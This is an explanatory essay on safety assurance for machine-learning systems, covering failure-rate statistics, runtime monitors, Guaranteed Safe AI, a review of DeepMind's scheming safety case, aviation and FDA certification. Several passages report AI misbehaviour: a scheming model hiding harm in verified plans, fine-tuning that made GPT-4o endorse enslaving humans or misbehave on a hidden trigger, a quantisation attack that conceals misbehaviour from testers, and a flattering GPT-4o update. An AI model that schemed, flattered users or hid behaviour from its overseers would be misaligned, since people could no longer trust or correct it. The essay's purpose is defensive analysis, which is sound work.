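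When several AI agents work together, the rules they work under are also part of the system. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had language models play a game in which three agents must together contribute enough resources to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides which of them the game eliminates. Chen tested five rules on seven models in 33,924 games. Depending on the model, the average share of agents eliminated was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the least safe rule than under the safest. No rule was safest for all models. Under the rule that eliminates the richest agent, the average share eliminated was 9% with Gemini 3 Pro and 58% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The game is far removed from any real deployment, but in it safety depended on the combination of model and rule.

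### From a limit on accidents to a limit on the network

The bus calculation derives a collision rate from the network's miss rate. A manufacturer that must meet a safety target needs the reverse calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency-braking system. A camera on the taxiing aircraft films the way ahead, a network detects "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area.

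Pilots are supposed to look for these signs anyway, so the safety assessment classes a missing warning as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows such failures about once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this allowance among the parts of the system, so the network and its supporting software may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the same network had to stop an aircraft without a pilot's help, a missed sign could have worse consequences, and the allowed rate could be much lower.

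The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. A warning therefore fails to appear only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i),

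where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 20,000. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten can thus be good enough for a system that almost never overlooks it.

This works only if the misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not, because the images are successive views of the same scene. Glare that hides the sign in one image may hide it in all 12. In the worst case, the system always detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, so it misses the sign in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the limit.

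Pai answers that the formula sets the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the system on realistic image sequences. That is sensible, but it means that passing the test on single images is not enough, because the decisive requirement is for complete taxi operations. Confirming that requirement with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a missed warning. Pai's paper does not test a network and leaves false alarms to later work.

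### A simple controller in reserve

All these calculations require some trust in the network. Runtime assurance is meant to remove that need. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks whether a much simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety. If that is about to become impossible, the simple controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller but not the network.

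*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on research discussed below, describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture, which checks only a few steps ahead. On the shuttle, the monitor might run every 0.2 seconds. In two such steps the bus travels at most 2 metres, if a separate limiter keeps it to 18 km/h. Full braking takes another 7 metres, as calculated earlier. The simple controller therefore brakes as soon as the radar measures less than 9 metres of clear road. Until then the network can give any command, because the bus can still stop in time.

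This guarantees that the bus won't hit a stationary obstacle that the radar detects, even if somebody has planted a backdoor in the network. As before, it does not cover a child who runs out from the side or an obstacle that the radar misses. A bad network would make the bus stop constantly, which is a nuisance but mostly safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its simple controller has to be able to fly and land it.

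If the network missed every pedestrian in the first town, the radar would have to handle all the dangerous situations. Since the radar fails in 1% of them, the bus would have 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−4 collisions an hour, a thousand times as many as in the original calculation. To guarantee at most 10^−7 collisions an hour without relying on the network, the company would need a backup that fails at most once in 100,000 dangerous situations.

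### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply a similar idea to AI systems far more capable than a braking network. Their proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, uses the three components described at the start: a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. The AI proposes an action or plan, the verifier uses the world model to work out the consequences, and the proposal goes ahead only if it meets the specification within the agreed limit. On the shuttle, the specification would be "no collision", the world model would be the formula for the stopping distance, and the verifier would only have to compare two numbers.

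For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues envisage a ranked set of driving rules as the specification. The world model would describe the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and much of it would be probabilistic. Monitors would check during the journey that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a shorter list of rules would take over if they don't.

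The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the AI or on whether anybody understands its weights. If the verifier has checked a plan correctly, the guarantee holds even if a scheming model wrote the plan. However, such a model could still hide something harmful in a plan that passes the check. The reply to critics suggests requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which would convey at most one bit of information. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, and for these tasks the post suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey through its choice of answer.

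Critics object that the difficulty has moved into the world model. The post quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that such proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

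According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. At five steps a second, a system takes 18,000 steps an hour. Even if the model is wrong only once in a million steps, the chance that the proof fails could be 1.8% after an hour and 16% after a ten-hour day. The chance of an accident may be much lower, since not every error leads to one. But guaranteeing a failure rate of 10^−7 an hour from this formula alone would require an ε below about 6 in a trillion, and nobody could confirm such a figure by observing the world.

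The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Its author co-wrote the original paper but does not speak for everyone involved. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, a laboratory could check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if one can. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and the author concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. If the world departs from the model anyway, a monitor can detect this and switch the system to a more conservative mode. The post adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one has the advantage of making them explicit.

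The last point is true but is not evidence that the assumptions hold. The appeal to caution is stronger, and it works wherever engineers know which direction of error would be dangerous, as they do with a stopping distance. A monitor helps if the discrepancy affects something it measures, early enough for a response.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because carrying out a dangerous plan requires accurate predictions only about the things that plan involves, while the guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

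The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the reply says the approach isn't promising for chatbots. Natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safe conversation. The reply names electrical grids and supply chains as better candidates, where people already understand the relevant science. So developers of chatbots and general-purpose agents still have to rely mostly on evidence about the model and its safeguards.

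### An undefined system at Google DeepMind

The claim that a model is incapable of causing a given harm might hold in every setting. Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that an AI could cause severe harm through scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind used tests as evidence that the model lacked at least one of the two.

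Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six external reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They could not establish what the safety case covered, because "AI model" might mean the language model alone or also the software that turns it into an agent, its long-term memory, its tools and its guardrails.

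Even a claim that a model can't do something depends on the equipment the model has. A model that can't carry out a long deception when it starts every task afresh might manage it if it can keep notes. A test result therefore applies only to systems with no more equipment than the tested one.

The safety case was just as unclear about where the model would be used. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or across a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. It didn't say which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what supervision. The reviewers therefore didn't know how often dangerous situations would arise or how often the backup would fail. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands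 of casualties.

A clearer description of the system might also have exposed a weakness in the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has kept all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a scheming AI would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues point to the faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, but the losses from the CrowdStrike update are well above it. Both were accidents that required no stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of the usual checks. A model with similar access could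 do comparable damage in one step, even if people noticed immediately afterwards.

The review also has limits. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which may have an unpublished description of the system. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They praise DeepMind for publishing the safety case and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

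A workable rule is to define the system as everything the safety argument relies on. If the model had no internet access in the tests, the lack of internet access is part of the system. If the argument relies on employees to review code the model writes, the system includes those employees and the amount of code they can check in a day. This definition gives the guarantee a definite meaning, but a new tool or a busier review team can then invalidate the guarantee even if the model's weights stay the same.

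## How far a guarantee survives a change to the system

If a system consists of everything its safety argument relies on, a change to any of those things puts the old evidence in doubt. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, counts a record of good behaviour in use as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too severe. They grant that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but they write that this is rare, so the old record loses only some of its relevance. The main difficulty is working out how much relevance it loses.

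### What each kind of change invalidates

A change seldom invalidates all the evidence at once. (Whether it counts as a "substantial modification" under EU law is a separate question.)

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Proofs and tests of the old weights; the backup's failure rate in cases the network misses | Evidence about the procedure, if its definition allows the new data; limits that hold for any weights |
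| Fine-tuning | The same, including tests of behaviour unrelated to the new data | Limits that hold for any weights |
| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) | Proofs about the exact weights; tests of the original version | Records of the data and training; limits that hold for any weights |
| New system prompt | Tests that used the old prompt | Proofs that also cover the new inputs |
| New tools | Claims that the system can't do something; limits on damage that assumed the old tools | Proofs about single outputs |
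| Supplier's unannounced update | Possibly everything about the model, from a date the user doesn't know | Limits that the user enforces outside the model |
| New place of use | The rate of dangerous situations; tests on inputs from the old place | Proofs for inputs that also occur in the new place |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. Changing it does not change the model's weights, but all earlier tests used inputs that the model will no longer receive.

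Many companies build products on someone else's models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier may update such a model without notice, so the product's owner can't assume that the configuration that was assured will stay the same. A contract for a fixed version solves this until the supplier retires that version. Otherwise, the owner can send the model the same test requests every day and watch for changes, but a small batch can miss even a doubling of the failure rate. If an update raises the rate from 1% to 2%, a batch of 300 requests yields about six failures instead of three, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 requests, the increase is from about 30 failures to 60, which is very unlikely to be chance.

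Old test inputs are often still useful after a change to the system makes the old results unreliable. The shuttle company can test a retrained network on its recorded crossings, as long as it didn't use them for training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The number of weights changed and the narrowness of the new training data are poor guides to how much a model's behaviour will change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

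The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples requested it for a security class, so the code alone did not cause this. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved about half the time when the prompt contained a trigger, but less than 0.1% of the time without it. A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming and then repeats only the programming tests could miss this misbehavior.

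Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, so some questions reveal it far better than others. None of the learning schedules they tried for one narrow task gave better general behaviour while teaching the task equally well. However, the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to test again, but would still need to run the tests.

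In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. Repeating old tests after a change shows only that the new version still does well on what those tests measure.

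### What rounding does to a proof

Quantisation adds no training data. Its effect on a proof can be seen in the steering network from earlier, which has the neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). Suppose training had given it the output y = 1.13a − 1.12b. For drifts between −2 and 2 metres, the correction then peaks at 1.14 degrees, below the limit of 1.2.

If the manufacturer rounds the two weights to the nearest quarter, 1.13 becomes 1.25 and 1.12 becomes 1. The correction then reaches 1.25 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.5 degrees at x = 2, which breaks the limit. Each weight changed by only 0.12, but in opposite directions.

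Practical quantisation methods usually round more finely and lose little accuracy. A hostile trainer can still exploit them, as Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model within those ranges until the unrounded version behaved well. Anyone who tests that version finds nothing wrong, but quantising it brings the misbehaviour back, so testing needs to be done on the version that will run.

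### A better driver with the same safety monitor

The shuttle's collision rate depends on how often the radar fails when the network has missed a pedestrian. Retraching the network changes which pedestrians it misses, so the radar's failure rate in those cases can change even if nobody modifies the radar.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a safety monitor, a conventional program with a laser sensor, could trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same trips with the monitor on. The results for the second and fifth versions show what can go wrong.

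| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary, fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles, fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better, but the car as a whole was less safe with it. A larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't correct. If the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes, the car would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels in the experiment, but in the simulation it had 0.174.

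The simulated car was far too dangerous for any real road, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists but don't estimate how common it is. They conclude that engineers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. This problem affects the shuttle's collision rate for pedestrians but not its guarantee about stationary obstacles that the radar detects, because that guarantee holds whatever commands the network gives before the simple controller takes over.

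### What a clean record can prove

A short period of safe operation can't show that a system's failure rate is very low, which makes retesting after every change more of a burden. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by considering how likely a system is to keep working.

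If an assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible before seeing the system run, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The system therefore has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

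Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year. They also examined two methods that seemed to avoid the problem. Extrapolating from how quickly earlier fixes reduced the failure rate still required too much testing. Running several separately written programs in parallel helps only if they fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that at such low failure rates.

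Cars need a less extreme figure because human drivers are less reliable than aircraft systems. Traffic deaths in the US occur about 1.09 times per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Strigini (2021) cites this as 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 20 million miles in total by then.

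A larger fleet drives more miles, but software updates limit how many of them each version drives. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, this shows only that the death rate is at most 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than the human one would take 275 million miles without a death, which the fleet would need 69 weeks without an update to drive.

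Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about four million miles, or one week. This helps to spot a bad update quickly, but a version that causes few injuries might still cause too many deaths if its rare failures happen at high speed.

### Prior confidence and the worst case

These calculations ignore everything the engineers knew before the driving began. In a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so a realistic calculation should estimate how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already support.

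Bayesian statistics combines prior confidence with new evidence, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers rarely have grounds for so much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its engineering goal of one death in 10 billion miles. The method then considers every distribution of failure rates that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

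Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the limit that the company has to demonstrate. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p with probability 1 − θ. A car just over the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to expose by driving it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

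With prior confidence θ = 90% and a limit of one death in 100 million miles, Salako and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence requires 75.5 million miles without a death. Without any prior confidence, the zero-failure bound requires 300 million. If θ is only 50%, the formula gives 297 million, so the saving almost disappears. The saving therefore depends on high prior confidence, which itself needs evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) suggests basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Given Terrosi's experiment, this works only if the claim for the subsystem holds for any driver it might have to correct.

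### Counting the old version's record

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the method to a system that has changed. It adds one more probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one is.

Suppose the shuttle's old network has gone so many crossings without a miss that more would not raise confidence in it. The company has retrained the network and wants 95% confidence that the new one misses at most p = 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. The engineering goal is a miss rate of at most ε = 1 in 10,000. Based on its development methods alone, the company is θ = 70% confident that a new network meets this goal. It is also φ = 90% confident that the retrained network is no worse than the old one.

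1. The old record leaves practically no doubt that the old network misses at most ε.
2. With probability φ, the new network is no worse, so it also misses at most ε.
3. With probability 1 − φ, the new network is worse. The cautious assumption is that it then misses slightly more than p.
4. After n new crossings without a miss, the confidence that it meets the limit is φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n].
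5. For this to reach 95%, the odds must rise from 9 to 1 (90%) to 19 to 1. Each clean crossing multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), or about 1.0009, so n must be at least 830.

This is the single-system formula with φ in place of θ. However long the old record is, its only effect is to let the company start from 90% instead of 70%.

| Basis for the claim | New crossings without a miss for 95% confidence | Days at ten crossings a day |
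|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound, no prior confidence | 2,995 | 300 |
| New network alone, θ = 70% | 2,329 | 233 |
| Old record, φ = 80% | 1,731 | 174 |
| Old record, φ = 90% | 830 | 83 |
| Old record, φ = 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the company could install the new network without testing it, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge is possible in theory. If the company chose 95% only because it sounded cautious, the whole guarantee would depend on that choice.

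### Where the probability must come from

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues want φ to be based on how often changes that looked like improvements did harm in systems of similar complexity with similar checks on changes. If the shuttle company had made 29 earlier updates and none had made the network worse, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of its updates make it worse. But the company would have needed thousands of crossings per update to know that none had done harm, because a rise from 1 miss in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 is hard to detect with fewer.

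Engineers have stronger support for claiming that a new system is no worse than the old one if the only change is an added independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action. Every dangerous failure of the new system is then also a failure of the old one, unless they have made a mistake in the design or analysis. Retraining gives no such assurance, since the new network may miss pedestrians that the old one saw. Even an added check can reduce one kind of harm but not another. SMIRK's second network, for example, reduced false detections but raised the share of missed pedestrians, so a company has to justify φ separately for each kind of harm.

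The exact wording of the claim also matters. Salako and colleagues consider a car that moves from City A to City B, where the company is 95% confident that conditions are no worse than in City A. At first, more clean miles in City A reduce the number needed in City B. Beyond about 460 million miles, further clean miles in City A increase the number needed in City B, eventually without limit.

This happens because 95% is the confidence across all the failure rates the car might have in City A. The other 5% could all lie in the case where the car is almost perfect in City A and just over the limit in City B. A longer clean record in City A makes that case more plausible relative to the others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the same φ for every possible failure rate of the old version, a stronger claim for which an assessor needs evidence.

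A simpler shortcut is to assess the new version as if it were the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the result is too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose that half of all old systems never fail and the other half fail once in ten uses, while the new versions of the failing half fail once in 1,000 uses. After 100 uses of a new version without a failure, someone who applied the old figures would be more than 99.99% sure that it never fails. The correct figure is 52.5%, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses will usually survive 100 uses too.

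The old record must also contain enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes four errors. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses a danger twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that using such coarse data, even with deliberate caution, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Their example also labels each decision with the software version, weather, type of road and speed. Without such labels, a company that moves to a rainier town can't pick out the part of its record that still applies.

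### Releasing a new version in stages

A company can limit the harm from an unproven version by releasing it gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes using each period of safe operation to justify a limited amount of further operation. Small extensions are easier to justify. By the earlier formula, after a million miles without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 50%, but the chance of another 100,000 is 91%.

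Railways traditionally update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because each new assessment takes so long. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster process for driverless trains. Engineers first test the new neural network alone, then in a simulated train, and then with the real hardware and sensors. On the track, it first runs in "shadow mode", receiving real data without controlling the train. It then takes control in field tests, and an independent assessor reviews all the evidence before release.

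The shuttle company could gather its 830 crossings in shadow mode without exposing anybody to the new network's mistakes. This works for a network that only detects pedestrians, but less well for one that steers, because the recorded scenes show the results of the old network's steering.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future versions before they exist. Under the statute reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, a change doesn't need a new application if it is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan". According to FDA slides summarising the statute, the device must also remain safe and effective without any change, so a maker can't use a promised update to justify a device that isn't yet safe and effective.

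FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for devices that use AI:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release versions that fit the plan without submitting each one.

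Apple has such a plan for its Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature (IRNF), software that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in data from the Apple Watch. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, the plan lists software modifications that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms and includes a protocol Apple must follow to verify and validate each change. It also specifies test methods for determining whether the result is substantially equivalent to version 2.0 of the feature. Apple can release a new version under the plan only if the change is inside the region and the new version passes the tests.

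Comparing every new version with version 2.0 limits the total loss in accuracy over many updates. If Apple could instead compare each version with the one before it and accept a loss of one percentage point each time, accuracy could fall ten points over ten updates without any version failing a test. Other plans also allow large changes. According to Citeline, Beacon Biosignals may change both the machine-learning model in SleepStageML, its software for identifying sleep stages from brain signals, and the steps before and after the model.

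The FDA approves a procedure in these cases, but the guarantee depends on testing every model the procedure produces. Suppose the shuttle company had a similar plan and installed a retrained network only if it missed no pedestrians in 2,995 fresh crossings. A network that misses more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians would pass less than 5% of the time, however the company had trained it. This is close to translation validation for compilers, in which engineers check each binary and so don't have to trust the compiler.

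The risk accumulates over several updates. If ten successive candidates were all slightly over the limit, the chance that at least one passed could reach 40%. To keep this chance below 5% for the whole plan, the company would have to allow each such candidate only a 0.5% chance of passing, which takes 5,296 crossings per candidate.

The quality of the training still matters. Suppose only one candidate in a hundred is good and never misses anybody, while the other 99 are just over the limit. The good one passes, but so do about five of the bad ones, so roughly 83% of the networks that pass are bad. A final test can make a good procedure safer, but the models that pass it won't reliably be good if the procedure is bad. This is a reason for a regulator to review the development method as well as the final test.

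Such plans suit devices with a narrow task and a clear standard for correct output. Doctors can judge whether a recording shows atrial fibrillation, so Apple can count the errors each new version makes. A chatbot has no comparable standard, and a plan can only require tests for problems that somebody has anticipated. If OpenAI had worked under such a plan in April 2025, with its existing tests as the protocol, the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have passed.

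## Process and product certification in safety-critical engineering

Under a change control plan like Apple's, the regulator approves a way of making changes, and the company may release each new version that passes the tests. Aviation has separated such decisions for much longer. An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers, and each covers something different.

### The certificates behind one aircraft

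A type certificate covers an aircraft design. The manufacturer uses analysis, ground tests and test flights to show an authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that aircraft built to this design will meet the safety rules. A production certificate covers the factory's ability to build the design repeatedly. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, which must match the approved design and be in a safe condition to fly. Under US rules, a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate gets its airworthiness certificate without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also approves design organisations, which may approve minor changes to their own designs.

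The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the distinction matters. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. This was a design fault, so every aircraft of the type had it. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The design included the bolts, so this was a production fault, and inspectors had to check each aircraft for it.

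| Approval | What it covers | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | One design | One trained model and the software around it |
| Production certificate | The factory's ability to repeat the design | Copying the weights without errors |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | One vehicle that runs the approved weights on working hardware |
| Design organisation approval | A company's competence to design and to check its designs | A developer and its training procedure |

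Production is the easy part of certifying an AI system. If the shuttle company buys a thousand buses, it can check that each bus has an exact copy of the approved model by comparing a hash of the weights on the bus with the approved model's hash.

A factory inspector can measure a part against a drawing and reject it if it is a millimetre too long. A training procedure, like a factory, turns out one model after another, but there is no drawing of the correct weights to check them against. In aviation terms, retraining the network is therefore a design change, and the shuttle company's twenty training runs produced twenty designs that met the same specification.

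Aviation regulators let approved organisations sign off minor changes to their own designs, but even an experienced manufacturer needs a type certificate for a new aircraft design. By this standard, approving a developer's training procedure could at most replace separate approval for minor model updates. It is hard to classify retraining as minor in advance, because fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to code.

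The Swiss company Daedalean develops a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its chief executive told Vertical, a helicopter magazine, that the company locks the system's trained network before loading it into the aircraft, so the network doesn't learn in flight. Improved versions could arrive as periodic updates.

### What DO-178C requires

Authorities approve an aircraft's software as part of the aircraft's design. Manufacturers usually show that the software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US non-profit RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out how serious a failure of the software could be. This severity determines the software's level, which sets how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet.

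| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Someone other than the developer must do the checking for 30 of the objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B.

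Much of the work is tracing. Suppose the system must warn the pilots if the landing gear is up, the aircraft is low and the throttle is closed. Engineers break this high-level requirement down into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They then record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that the records must work in both directions. Tracing from requirements to code reveals requirements that nobody has implemented, while tracing back reveals code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

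The tests then show whether the code works as intended. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the landing-gear warning. In one, all three conditions hold and the warning must sound. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the warning must stay silent. If the programmer had written "low or throttle closed" instead of "low and throttle closed", two of the tests would expose the mistake.

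DO-178C requires more thorough work where a failure would be worse, but none of its objectives sets a maximum failure rate. For equipment that wears out, engineers calculate how often it will fail and compare the result with a limit, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low for software, as shown earlier.

### From careful work to a failure rate

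Critics object that nobody has established how this work relates to a failure rate. Software that meets 71 objectives is presumably better than software that meets 26, but there are no data on how much better. A safety analyst who assumes one failure in a billion hours because the software is Level A is therefore guessing. In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported that analysts who re-examined airborne software after its certification still found errors, and found no clear difference between Level A and Level B.

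Most of the objectives also concern whether the code meets its requirements. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the software largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification allowed it to act on readings from a single sensor, which was faulty.

Defenders of the standard point to its record. Airliners have depended on software to move their control surfaces since the late 1980s, and there is no widely accepted case of a fatal airliner crash in which the code failed to do what its requirements said. In one serious incident, in 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight-control computers could not handle an unusual pattern of false sensor data. This, too, was a weakness in the algorithm's design rather than a coding error.

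The record is good evidence, but it can't establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. If a type of aircraft flies 300 million hours without a crash caused by software, the zero-failure bound shows with 95% confidence that such crashes happen at most once in 100 million hours, a rate ten times the limit. Pooling the hours of many types would give a lower figure, but only for an average over very different software. The record also reflects backup systems, trained pilots and the reuse of proven designs, so it can't show how much of the safety is due to DO-178C.

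A better argument is that careful development supports a different claim, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby call such software "possibly perfect". Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for a long time without a failure. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about how often the program would fail if it did have such a fault, there is about a 97% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without a failure. Without this prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation gave only 50%.

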